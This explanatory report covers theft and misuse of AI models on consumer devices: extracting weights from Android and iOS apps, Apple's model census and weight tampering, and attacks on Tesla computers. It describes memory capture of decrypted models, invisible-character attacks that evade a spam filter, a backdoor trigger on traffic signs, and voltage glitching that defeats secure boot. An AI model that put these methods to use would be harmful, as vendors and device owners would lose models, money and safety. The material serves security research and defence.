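# Theft and Misuse of AI Models Embedded in Consumer Devices

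## What is inside a device that runs its own AI model?

An on-device model is an AI model that a phone, browser, car or other product stores and runs on its own hardware, without sending each request to a remote server. Phones use such models to transcribe speech and summarise messages, and cars use them to spot pedestrians. The company that trained the model may have spent a lot of money on it and may treat it as a trade secret, but every customer gets a working copy. Model theft here means copying the model out of the product, and misuse means using it for something its maker never intended, whether or not anyone copies it.

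### The numbers and the layout

A model of this kind is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. A program sets the weights during training by running the calculation on a very large number of examples and shifting each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. The architecture is the layout of the layers, without the weights. Inference means running the trained model on a new input.

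Most of a model's value is in its weights. A rival can often reconstruct the layout from published research, but the weights come only from training, which takes data and computing time. Someone who has both the layout and the weights has white-box access, meaning they can follow every step of the calculation, while an ordinary user sees only the answers.

Size is the main obstacle to putting a large model on a phone, and the usual solution is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with *N* weights at *b* bits each takes up *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. Bonsai 27B, a language model that the American company PrismML (2026) released in July, has 27.8 billion weights and needs about 54 gigabytes at the standard 16 bits per weight. In the smallest version, each weight is either −1 or +1, and groups of weights share a scaling factor. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* reports an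 average of 1.125 bits per weight, which gives the advertised size of 3.9 gigabytes (27.8 billion × 1.125 / 8). One 16-bit factor for every 128 weights would account for the extra eighth of a bit. A much bigger model would not fit on an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory, because an app can use only about 6 of them for the model and its working data.

### From the training run to the processor

Huang, Zheng and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, gives the example of an app that checks photographs of skin for melanoma. The developer trains the model on servers, where the weights are in readable form but only staff and successful intruders can get at them.

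Next the developer quantizes the weights and packs them into a file in one of a few standard formats, such as Google's LiteRT or Apple's Core ML. The file also holds the architecture, a description of the inputs the model takes, and extras such as the labels for its outputs. A phone's software has to parse all of this, so the layout is standard, which also helps anyone else who opens the file. Huang and colleagues count recognisable file formats among the things an attacker may know in advance.

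The phone then receives the file, either inside the app or as a separate download. Google uses separate downloads for its language models. Chrome downloads Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser first estimates the speed of the computer's graphics processor, then picks a larger or smaller variant to match, and later replaces the whole file at every update. On Android, a system service called AICore holds the weights, and apps send it their requests, according to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation.

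Once in storage, the skin model is readable unless its developer encrypted it. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes encryption as an option developers can turn on when they build an app, and researchers have repeatedly extracted unencrypted models from published apps.

Encryption protects the file only until the app uses it. Processors ordinarily work with the unencrypted weights, so the device has to decrypt them first. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes how this happens on the company's phones. A system service checks that the app has permission to use the model, gets the key from a small program in a protected area, decrypts the model and passes it to the chips that will run it. This design protects the key well, but it leaves a readable copy of the model on the device. How hard that copy is to reach depends on what protects the memory that holds it.

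In the last step, inference, the app resizes the photograph and turns it into numbers. The runtime, the software that carries out the calculation, divides the work among the main processor, the graphics processor and any dedicated AI chip, and keeps intermediate results in memory alongside the weights. The user receives a prediction and a suggestion to see a dermatologist. Normally all of this happens in memory that the operating system controls, so an owner who controls the operating system can read that memory. The exception is a device that runs some or all of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the operating system and meant to keep data secret even from the device's owner.

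Apple's biggest on-device model of 2026 has 20 billion weights, too many for a phone's working memory. The full model stays in flash storage, and the device loads only the parts that suit each request, with 1 to 4 billion weights active at a time. A snapshot of memory would therefore capture only part of the model.

### Why makers accept the exposure

Makers could avoid most of this by keeping their models on servers. They ship them anyway because local inference keeps personal data on the device, works without a connection, removes the network delay and costs the maker nothing per request. Health care and finance add another reason. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that rules in these fields often restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers. Cost matters more as models begin to act as agents, which carry out a task in many steps.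 PrismML points out that an agent may call its model hundreds of times for one job, and a cloud service charges for every call.

Models that run on consumer devices are still small compared with the largest cloud models, but they can now do useful work. Gemini Nano in Chrome, which comes in variants of about 2 and 4 billion weights, can summarise, proofread and rewrite text. Google advises developers to send harder requests to the cloud. The models take up about 4 gigabytes once installed, and Chrome requires roughly 20 gigabytes of free space before it will download them, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) reports that hundreds of millions of devices use Google's runtime for such models.

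The next generation, Gemini Nano 4, processes images and audio as well as text. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) introduced its foundation in April, when Google promised that the new model would be up to four times faster than earlier versions and use up to 60% less battery. By late August, Google had listed the first phones to carry it, according to *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026).

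Bonsai 27B is at the upper end of what fits on a phone. On an iPhone 17 Pro it produces 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Across 15 benchmarks the phone version averages 76.1, against 85.0 for the uncompressed original. Its score for tool calling, the ability to operate other software, falls further, from 80.0 to 66.0 in PrismML's own table, although PrismML writes that tool calling stays within a few points of the original. That description fits the larger laptop version better, which scores 74.0. Desktop computers with a good graphics card can hold larger models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that small models may look better on benchmarks than in real use.

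Not all of these models are worth stealing. PrismML gives Bonsai away under a free licence, so a thief would gain nothing by copying it off a phone. Gemini Nano 4 is a less clear case, because Google built it on Gemma 4, whose weights are public. The maker of such a product may only have to protect what it added to the public base, such as further training on private data or LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a shared model for one task, such as proofreading. A company that trained its model from scratch has to protect the whole file.

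### When the lawful owner is the attacker

Phone security normally protects the owner from thieves, malware and prying apps, but a company that wants to keep a model secret from its customers must protect the model from the phone's owner. Security engineers call this the man-at-the-end problem. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) defines it as one in which attackers have full control of the machine and can study the software in their own lab with debuggers, simulators and similar tools. The defender can rely only on remote servers and protections built into the software itself. For language models, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the code, weights, memory and intermediate results as things that local access can expose but a cloud service would not.

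The owner of a device also has more time to attack the model inside it. A cloud provider can count an account's requests, slow them down or close the account, but nobody can do that to a phone with its network switched off. If today's techniques fail, the owner can wait for better ones.

An attacker may need to open only one phone, because app stores distribute the same model to every customer. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. In a preliminary trial on a simple network, existing defences gave some protection against an attacker who knew nothing of the target's internals. Against an attacker who had opened another device with the same model, all of them failed except retraining the model with different settings, which takes substantial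 resources to do for each device. Chrome matches the model variant to the hardware, so an attacker needs more devices, but only one per variant.

Not every attacker owns the target device. Huang and colleagues classify attackers by where they interfere. An input-level adversary controls only the model's input data, such as the picture in front of the camera. A model-level adversary obtains the stored model and copies or alters it. An execution-level adversary watches or disturbs the model while it runs, and may recover weights or private data from memory.

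Huang and colleagues say the model-level adversary is often the most practical, because the maker delivers the file to the attacker's own device. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on somebody else's. Huang and colleagues rate the input-level adversary as less realistic because users normally decide what their phones take in. That seems right for a skin-checking app but doubtful for a car, whose cameras take in whatever stands beside the road. The same survey opens with an attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a traffic-sign model and then sets it off by marking real signs. Defence research has concentrated more on theft than on adversarial attacks. In the 71 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, theft of intellectual property accounts for about a quarter of the work on attacks and half of the work on defences. Adversarial attacks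 account for roughly a third of the attack papers, but none of the defence papers addresses them.

Some execution-level attacks target the hardware through side channels or fault injection. A side channel is unintended physical evidence of a computation, such as its timing or electromagnetic emission. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example through its supply voltage, so that it skips or miscalculates a step. Both methods matter most where the weights never appear in memory that the device's owner can read.

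Huang and colleagues distinguish between reaching a model and recovering one. An attacker who has the device may find the model file but be unable to use it if the developer chose unusual encryption or a custom runtime, at least until someone works out how the app turns the file back into a model.

### Copying, imitating, misusing and breaking in

"Model theft" covers acts that need different access and call for different defences. One is direct extraction, which means copying a model's file, memory contents or parameters from the device that runs it. If it succeeds completely, the attacker has the original weights.

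In query-based extraction, or distillation, an attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without needing the original's weights. The resulting surrogate model behaves like the original to some degree. This works as well against a cloud service as against a phone, so moving a model back to the server does not prevent it.

An attacker can misuse a model where it is installed, without copying it. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) studies an intruder who has already broken into a computer and then uses Chrome's Gemini Nano there, through the interface that the browser offers to websites. The victim is the computer's owner, and Google loses no secret.

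An attacker who steals from a developer's servers also gets the original weights, but faces quite different obstacles. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a hypothetical intruder who has reached the unencrypted weights on a company's server but has no physical access to it, and so must send an enormous file out over the network, hidden in the model's responses to fake user accounts. The file's size protects the company in that case, but not when the model is on a phone, because the maker has already sent the file to the customer.

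Real attacks can combine these acts. Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who owns a device that disguises the weights before they leave its TEE. The attacker records the disguised weights, identifies the public model the maker started from, and then queries the device to collect a little training data, typically less than 1% of the original set. The attacker then builds a surrogate, as in distillation, but starts with evidence about the real weights. A maker that limits queries but leaves the disguised weights visible blocks only part of this attack.

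## How easily can models be copied from phones and computers?

Copying an unencrypted model from an app takes little more than downloading the app and unpacking it. Researchers who searched Android apps could read between a third and two thirds of the models they found, depending on how they counted. Copying an encrypted model takes more work, because the attacker has to run the app and capture the weights after the app decrypts them. This attack has worked on popular commercial products, but its published success rates come from a few dozen apps. A later team tried it on ten other models and did not recover a complete copy of any.

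### Reading the file and reading the memory

Static extraction takes the model from the app's files without running the app. An app reaches the phone as a package, essentially a compressed folder, which the attacker unpacks and searches for files that resemble models. File names are only a partial guide. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention, so its search also considered a file's size, its folder and whether the app contained software for running models. If the model file is unencrypted and in a common format, publicly available software can open it and show both the architecture and the weights.

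A program can tell encrypted files from readable ones by measuring their entropy, which is how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Good encryption makes every value about equally common, so *H* is close to its maximum of 8 bits per byte. In the study by Sun and colleagues, unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the program counted a file as encrypted if it scored 7.99 or more. Compressed files also score high, so the program identified them by file type and excluded them.

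Attackers use dynamic extraction on models that fail this test. They install the app on a phone they control, start the feature that uses the model and inspect the app's memory. They don't need to break the cipher or find the key, because the app decrypts the model to run it. Encryption therefore protects the model in the app store and in storage, but not while the phone is running it.

Extra layers of encryption don't change this, because the app has to undo all of them. One loan app in the study encrypted each of its models, then bundled them and encrypted the bundle. Sun and colleagues still found readable models in its memory. Another app, a malware detector, left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand input features, apparently on the assumption that nobody could use the model without knowing its inputs. The researchers captured the decrypted list too.

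Timing was rarely a problem. In 12 of the 15 extractions described individually, the decrypted model was still in memory when the app had finished with it and was about to release the space. Developers could leave less time for copying by wiping the memory earlier, but they can't eliminate the opportunity unless they keep the decrypted weights somewhere the phone's owner can't read, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE).

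The two routes differ most in scale. A program can unpack tens of thousands of apps unattended, but dynamic extraction needs a person to register an account, find the right feature and work out where in memory the model begins. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app. Some camera apps took less than an hour, but several lending and banking apps would not start the feature without a local phone number or bank account.

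### The baseline: 46,753 Android apps

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They found on-device models in 1,468 of the apps (about 3%). The models in 602 of those apps (41%) were not encrypted.

Encryption rates differ widely between stores. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% on Tencent's store and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. More than three quarters of the apps with models came from 360 Mobile Assistant, so the average understates the problem on Google Play, where roughly three in four left their models unprotected. The unencrypted share is also higher when counted by model instead of by app. Of 6,522 models, 4,254 had no encryption, which is 65%, although the paper reports 77%.

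Their best-known result is that models could still be extracted from 66% of protected apps. Of the 866 apps with encrypted models, the team tried 82, got the AI feature to run in 29 and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the 29 apps, so the printed figure is slightly too high, and 22% of the 82 attempted. Neither percentage is a success rate for encrypted apps in general. Most of the other apps were dropped because the researchers could not install them, observe them or start the feature, and those failures are not evidence of how good the encryption was. The team also chose its Chinese apps partly because their models were popular.

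Popularity mattered because many apps share the same models. The 18 extractions affected 347 apps, which used the same models with the same protection. Most app developers license face recognition from specialists such as SenseTime or Megvii, the company behind Face++, rather than train their own, and they receive the same encrypted file as the vendor's other customers. One model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person rather than a photograph, appeared in 81 apps, so an attacker can extract it from whichever app is easiest to open.

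Sun and colleagues also tried to put a price on a stolen model. They began with licence fees. Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices, and a thief who would otherwise have bought one saves that amount. They then estimated what it would cost to build a comparable model from scratch:

- $9,000 to label 750,000 images at 1.2 cents each
- $725,000 for five engineers at $145,000 for a year
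- $38,040 for a year of storage and computing

The total is $772,040, and salaries make up 94% of it, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the job takes five people a year. The study also estimates the vendor's possible losses, reasoning that a competitor with a stolen model could undercut the original and that each app customer lost would cost the vendor at least $10,000. It puts these losses in the millions of dollars but calls the analysis subjective, and it has no case of a vendor that actually lost that much. The closest it came to observing misuse was 60 cases in which different companies' apps carried the same model licence, including one licence shared by twelve companies. This suggests that licences were copied, which lets an app use the vendor's software without paying, but the study does not establish that anyone stole the weights.

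### Later surveys and their denominators

The largest search since then produced a number that is easy to misread. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write in their review that it extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The original, by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, claims less. The team located about 16,500 model files in about 210,000 app packages dating from 2020 onwards. Many were copies of one another, and only about 3,000 were distinct. Static extraction gave readable weights for 48.81% of the files and 33.83% of the distinct models, which works out at roughly 8,000 files and 1,000 models. (The same number turns up in Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, the earliest survey of the field, but there 16,500 is the number of apps the authors searched.)

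Nayan and colleagues repeated the dynamic attack with the tool that Sun and colleagues had built. The tool handles two common file formats, and only 27 distinct models in the collection were both encrypted and in one of those formats. The team picked ten at random and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked observation, some never started the feature, and others asked for foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The tool also identifies models in memory by words and version marks specific to well-known formats, so it becomes less effective as developers move to newer ones.

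*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on several real apps in which the same approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Sometimes it captured a model without the description of its inputs and outputs, so the model could not be run under normal conditions. In other cases the app used a decryption routine that the tool did not support, and the captured memory held no valid model. The researchers worked around the first problem by watching what data the app passed to its model and using that to fill in the missing description.

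These trials suggest that a patient attacker can often take an encrypted model from a particular app, but that taking them in bulk remains difficult. The obstacles were mostly nuisances, and a thief who lives in the right country and has a bank account there would not face the ones that stopped the researchers most often.

An attacker can also use a protected model without extracting it. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) started from 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play, identified 2,207 with on-device models and kept 1,511 after trying them by hand. Its tool looks for the few functions through which the rest of an app uses its model, works out the order in which the app normally calls them, and then calls them itself with an input the attacker chooses. The app's own code handles decryption and any licence check, so the attacker doesn't have to understand either. The tool got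 the same result that the app produced in normal use for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (83%).

The weights of the 1,250 models never left the apps, although people sometimes cite the models as stolen. The attacker can instead query a model as often as they like because no server counts the queries, and query-based extraction requires this kind of access. In 90% of the apps that worked, the outputs contained detailed numbers, such as the coordinates of facial features or the probability that the eyes are open. Most of the rest were photo editors that returned only a finished picture.

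The results from the same sample differ depending on whether models or apps are counted. Of its 15,435 models, 61% were readable, 37% were in custom formats that common software cannot parse and 2% were encrypted. But only 27% of the apps relied on readable models, while 68% used custom formats. A custom format makes the file harder to open elsewhere, but it did little to prevent reuse because the app can read its own format. Ren and colleagues reused models from 978 apps whose models had some form of protection.

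### Apple's own models in 2026

Researchers have studied iPhones less, partly because Apple makes app files harder to collect. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,907 apps and found 1,883 models in 334 of them, with an average size of 0.45 megabytes. The sample leaned towards apps likely to contain AI, so it doesn't show how common such models are. The paper classed models in Apple's Core ML format as half-open, meaning that an outsider could see their structure but not their trained weights. Even so, the study's adversarial examples fooled ten Core ML models with an average success rate of 75%.

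*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) is a census of the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. The researchers took models from six system images (the files Apple distributes for installing its software), an old iPhone X, and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1. The virtual iPhone was jailbroken, meaning the researchers had removed Apple's restrictions on what its owner can do. System images are public downloads, so a thief could get many of these models without owning an Apple device.

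The models do small, specific jobs, such as sorting text messages, predicting when the battery will finish charging, ranking search results and detecting Siri's wake word. The virtual phone alone had 320 model files. Across all sources the team counted 1,137 artifacts, meaning single-file models, compiled bundles and loose files of weights. The total counts copies, so a model that appears on a phone, a tablet and a television box may be counted more than once. An ordinary Mac, examined separately, had 361 compiled bundles that are not included in the total.

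Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 (32%) had readable parameters. For many of the compiled bundles, the researchers tested this by reading a sample of up to 64 kilobytes from each weight file as ordinary decimal numbers. A file passed as readable if at least 95% of the numbers were finite and their spread was not extremely large. Encrypted bytes would normally fail, because random data read this way gives numbers of wildly different sizes. A sample that consists of one repeated number passes, but it is weak evidence of learned weights. A stricter test that excludes these cases reduced the number of readable weight files from 281 to 238 and their combined size from 370 to 177 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly larger than a megabyte). Agyemang and colleagues don't give a similarly stricter count for the 368 artifacts.

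The true number could also be higher. Compressed models may hold readable weights outside the sampled portion, and the team's software detected no encryption in any of the weight containers it examined. Software written for specific formats could read many of the files that the quick scan could not interpret. Apple does not document the compiled format, but the weights are stored as plain numbers, preceded by at most a short index. The researchers converted 155 compiled bundles into a form that standard desktop tools can load and run.

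An attacker who runs a model at home can test inputs before using them. The filter for text messages in Indian English classified all 20 of the researchers' test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters between the letters changed its classification of 13. A spammer could test wordings in the same way. The result would also apply to other Apple products, because the company ships the same files widely. All 22 single-file models in the iPad image matched their iPhone counterparts byte for byte. Of the 100 compiled bundles for Apple TV, 51 were identical to copies elsewhere and another 33 had matching metadata.

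For the census, the researchers also altered two models. The first, a tiny model with a 208-byte weight file, decides how the phone should present suggestions. They overwrote four of its weights (16 bytes) with extreme values, and on seven of eight test inputs the answer switched from grouping events together to showing the most recent. The eighth input ended in a tie. The second model predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, and reversing the signs of 64 bytes of its weights changed its answer on every test input. The system loaded both altered models without an error, and the researchers found no check on the weights at the time of use.

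The risk of tampering is limited because Apple keeps these files on a sealed, read-only part of the disk and checks the seal when the device starts. The researchers could write to it only because their virtual phone was jailbroken, and restarting the phone restored the original behaviour. An intruder with full privileges on a normal iPhone could read the models but not change them this way. Someone who controlled the startup process could make a lasting change, but would already have far more direct ways to interfere with the phone. The researchers also did not observe any system feature acting on an altered answer.

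Agyemang and colleagues set out to study task-specific models, and their inventory is too small to include Apple's largest on-device language model. The 687 weight files they collected total about 0.8 gigabytes, while that model's 20 billion weights would need 2.5 gigabytes even at one bit each. The census therefore does not show whether that model's weights are readable. If they are, the stored file would be the natural target, since the device never loads the whole model into memory at once.

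### What Apple was asked, and what it answered

The researchers sent Apple three reports. One described a crash that occurs when an app loads Apple's own hand-gesture model. The other two concerned internal information left in model files, namely codes from Apple's build system and the address of a storage location that outsiders could not reach. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the crash affects only the app that loads the model and "does not cross a security boundary". Agyemang and colleagues agree, and class the crash as a reliability defect.

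None of the three reports was about readable weights. The team also chose not to report two other findings to Apple. One was the missing check on altered weights, which can be exploited only by someone who controls the device. The other was that Apple's message filters labelled eight or nine of ten homemade phishing messages as "transactional", the category for things like receipts and delivery notices. The team saw this as a question of how well the filter works. Apple's answer is therefore good evidence of how the company regards the crash and the leaked internal details, but not that it considered the 16-byte edit or the exposure of its weights and judged them harmless.

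### Carelessness, or little worth hiding?

Developers may leave a model file readable by mistake or because they see no point in encrypting it. Concern about speed is a poor reason to skip encryption, since Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Inconvenience is a stronger reason, because the available tools often work with only one vendor's products or one file format, and someone has to manage the keys.

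Many makers seem to consider how valuable their models are when deciding whether to encrypt them. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, more than 79% of apps built on SenseTime's software had protected models, compared with around 20% for TensorFlow and NCNN, which Google and Tencent give away. SenseTime makes money by selling models. Some commercial software also includes encryption support, so part of the difference may reflect how easy encryption was for app developers.

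Many developers have little of their own to protect. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) found that many models in Android apps resemble one another and started out as public models from the internet. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) explains that training from scratch is expensive, so developers take a free model from TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library, and adjust it to their task.

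Apple is the clearest example of a company that seems to leave models unencrypted by choice. It offers model encryption to outside developers, so it almost certainly knows about the option, yet the census detected no encryption on hundreds of Apple's own small models. A rival would gain little from copying a battery predictor. This explanation is an inference from Apple's behaviour, because the company gives no reason in its published exchange with the researchers.

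Some vendors were unaware of the risks of leaving models unprotected. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Of the four with unencrypted models, one hadn't known that its models could leak and another hadn't realised what a leak could lead to. The other two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for better hardware. The fifth vendor had encrypted its models and began internal discussions about improving their protection. None of the five said that the models weren't worth protecting, although one assumed that any data users obtained would have no practical use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also attribute the lack of protection to developers knowing little about model theft or how to prevent it.

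Resale value is also too narrow a test of whether a model needs protection. Huang, Hu and Chen successfully attacked all ten apps they tried by matching each app's model to a closely related public one, so even a model adapted at little expense can help an attacker if its file is open to comparison. Of the 1,468 apps with models in the survey by Sun and colleagues, 872 used liveness detection, and more than 100 used on-device models for banking or loans. If an attacker learns to fool a liveness check, the lender and the person being impersonated may lose money, whatever the model was worth. Leaving a model readable seems reasonable for a battery predictor but is much harder to defend for one that verifies loan applicants' identities.

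## What can be recovered from a resold, scrapped or captured device?

A used device normally still holds its maker's AI model, because wiping it for sale removes the owner's data but not the software that runs the product. Extracting a usable copy of the model is harder. People who bought old Tesla computers or took apart captured drones have recovered passwords, crash records, program code and encryption keys, but none of them has reported running the maker's model outside the device. A team from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) came closest, finding that it could extract the key to the encrypted weights in one generation of Tesla's driving computer.

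### An ordinary purchase

Extraction by resale means buying a device, copying its model, and then keeping the device or selling it on. The maker has little chance of noticing because it usually plays no part in the sale of a used device, and the seller has no reason to ask what the buyer wants it for. The device can also stay offline throughout, leaving the maker no network traffic to inspect, whereas breaking into a server or distilling a cloud model does produce traffic.

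If the buyer copies the model with software alone, the device still works and can be resold for most of what it cost. Attacks that involve soldering leave marks, which lower the resale price and may reveal what the buyer did to anyone who opens the case.

A factory reset doesn't prevent any of this. It deletes accounts, messages, photographs and settings, but leaves the models behind the camera, keyboard and voice assistant, because they are part of the system software that the next owner needs. Apple, for example, keeps the small models in the 2026 census on the same read-only part of the disk as the operating system. A reset may remove a separately downloaded model, but the device can usually download it again when the new owner turns the feature on.

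Most AI models on phones come in an app or system image that anyone can download, so there is no need to buy a phone to get them. Buying hardware makes more sense when the maker doesn't publish its software, as with most cars, or when the keys to the model are stored in the chip.

### Tesla's old computers

Most of the public evidence concerns Tesla, because its used computers are cheap and a small community of owners and researchers has studied them for years. Its cars have a media computer, which runs the screen and stores the driver's personal data, and a driving computer, which runs the Autopilot driver-assistance system and the neural networks that interpret the camera images. In the Model 3, these computers are separate circuit boards in one metal case, so a buyer gets both.

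In 2020 a researcher who calls himself greentheonly bought four used Tesla computers on eBay and found the previous owners' data on all of them. InsideEVs' *Tesla Data Leak* lists home and work locations, Wi-Fi passwords, calendar entries, address books and login cookies for Netflix accounts. Three of the computers came from Model 3s. The fourth, from a Model X, had been crushed, but its data was still readable. The reporters used the recovered data to contact the owners, two of whom confirmed that Tesla had recently replaced their computers as part of an upgrade.

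The researcher later examined 13 media computers, all with a Tesla service centre recorded as their last location. *Hacker buys old Tesla parts on eBay*, Inter Press Service's copy of a story by the journalist Dan Goodin, adds that a factory reset might not have removed everything, because the computers kept personal information in a database whose contents stayed on the storage chip until new data overwrote them.

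Accounts differ on how the computers got to eBay. One of InsideEVs' sources said that technicians had instructions to throw old units away or damage them first, and greentheonly had heard that a few blows with a hammer were enough. Intact units had sold for more than $500 before prices fell to about $150, while hammered ones could cost as little as $10 each in a boxful, so a technician who wanted to sell them had a financial reason to leave them intact. Ruffo (2020), in *Tesla*, a follow-up for the same site, reports that the company told one customer that thieves had taken some computers on their way back to the factory. Greentheonly replied that he had got five units from a homeless man who found them in a dumpster near a service centre.

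Tesla often removed a Model 3's computer because the owner had paid for a newer one, so the boards on sale tended to be a generation behind, a drawback for anyone who wanted the model. InsideEVs reported that the driving computer itself held no personal data. The investigation was about privacy and includes no mention of anyone trying to copy the networks from the three Model 3 units.

The parts were still easy to buy in March 2026, when *Running Tesla Model 3's Computer on My Desk*, by the security researcher xdavidhu, described starting up a car's computer at home. He found computers from crashed cars on eBay for $200 to $300 and a touchscreen for $175. The cable between them was the hardest part to find because Tesla doesn't make it separately. After an improvised connection burned out a chip, he had to order a second computer, and he bought an entire dashboard wiring harness for $80 to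 get the cable. He used Tesla's public wiring diagrams to work out what to connect.

The computer started and displayed the car's normal interface. It also accepted remote logins, but only with a key signed by Tesla, which the company gives to researchers who have already found a serious flaw. xdavidhu only explored the services that were open to him, and mentions extracting the software as something he might try later. His account shows that getting the hardware running costs little, but reading its model would take much more work.

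A driving computer can also contain evidence about a crash. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report on a lawsuit in which Tesla claimed that crash data could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers gave the hacker greentheonly a copy of the contents of the car's Autopilot unit, and within minutes he found the key data, which the system had marked for deletion. The copy presumably also contained Tesla's software, but he was looking for the car's records.

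### What outsiders learned from Tesla's older models

Tesla's model files were once much easier to read. In October 2018 a forum member called jimmy_d analysed the vision network in version 9 of the car's software in a post titled *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*. Tesla Motors Club's *Tesla's New Autopilot Neural Net is a 'Monster'* (2018) summarised the analysis. The post describes a single network that processed images from all eight cameras with the same weight file. The network used a layout that Google had published four years earlier, scaled up to roughly ten times the size, and had about five times as many weights as the comparable part of Tesla's previous network.

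The author calculated these sizes from the layer specifications and warned of possible errors. The post includes a good deal of information about the architecture that would be useful to a competitor, but the author doesn't claim that anyone copied the weights into a working network elsewhere.

A model may be hard to analyse even when the device's software can be read. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that the driving computer's software was unencrypted, and the team could see the layout of the network used to decide when to turn on the windscreen wipers. The team still treated the network as a black box because Tesla had quantized its calculations from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, and some of its layers were private designs that existed only as compiled code for the graphics processor.

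The team therefore used the car to run the model. They gave it altered images and read its estimate of the probability that the windscreen was wet. Each attempt took at least a second. They found an image that looked almost unchanged to a person but raised the estimate from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers.

A resold development board had already undone much of the benefit of locking the same generation of hardware in customers' cars. Tesla had tightened security in late 2017, and researchers found it nearly impossible to keep access to the driving computer. *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux* recounts how a group of them then bought a driving computer on eBay and found that it was an unlocked developer version, a purchase they described as sheer luck. With its help they worked out how to draw Autopilot's detections over camera footage, showing lanes, pedestrians, other vehicles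 and the space it classed as safe to drive in.

People with the right hardware can also reuse a model without reading its weights. Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) Full Self-Driving Beta software has leaked* (2021) reports that unreleased driving software was circulating among owners who had gained full control of their cars' computers. The software was leaked rather than taken from a scrapped car, and the owners did not need readable weights because their own cars could run it. One owner used it in Kyiv, where Tesla had not released it and where the road markings differed from those it had learned. Electrek's sources said that members of the group tried to limit its spread, although outsiders had attempted to buy it.

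### How a drop in voltage gets past the startup checks

Later Tesla computers encrypt their storage, and their chips start only software that Tesla has signed. The TU Berlin researchers got past these checks with fault injection.

A secure chip checks its software in stages. Permanent code in the chip reads a certificate from a separate memory chip, calculates its hash (a short number that changes if any part of the certificate changes) and compares the hash with a value stored permanently in the chip. If the two match, the chip uses that certificate to check the next one, and so on until it reaches the software. Every later check depends on the first comparison. An attacker can substitute their own certificate and sign the remaining software to match, but the first comparison should fail.

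A brief drop in the supply voltage can make the processor get the comparison wrong. If the drop is too short, nothing happens, and if it is too long, the chip restarts. If its length and timing are right, the chip accepts the false certificate, and all the later checks succeed because the attacker's signatures match it. Christian Werling, one of the researchers, said the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*.

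That remark was about the media computer, which the team attacked first and described in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023). In December 2023 the researchers presented a similar attack on the driving computer. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the Chaos Computer Club's summary of that talk, notes that Tesla's hardware security protects its models from competitors but also keeps outsiders from data that could help crash investigations. *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers* (Halfacree) reports that the team gained full control of the system and could extract any code and user data from it. They also obtained a key unique to that computer, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

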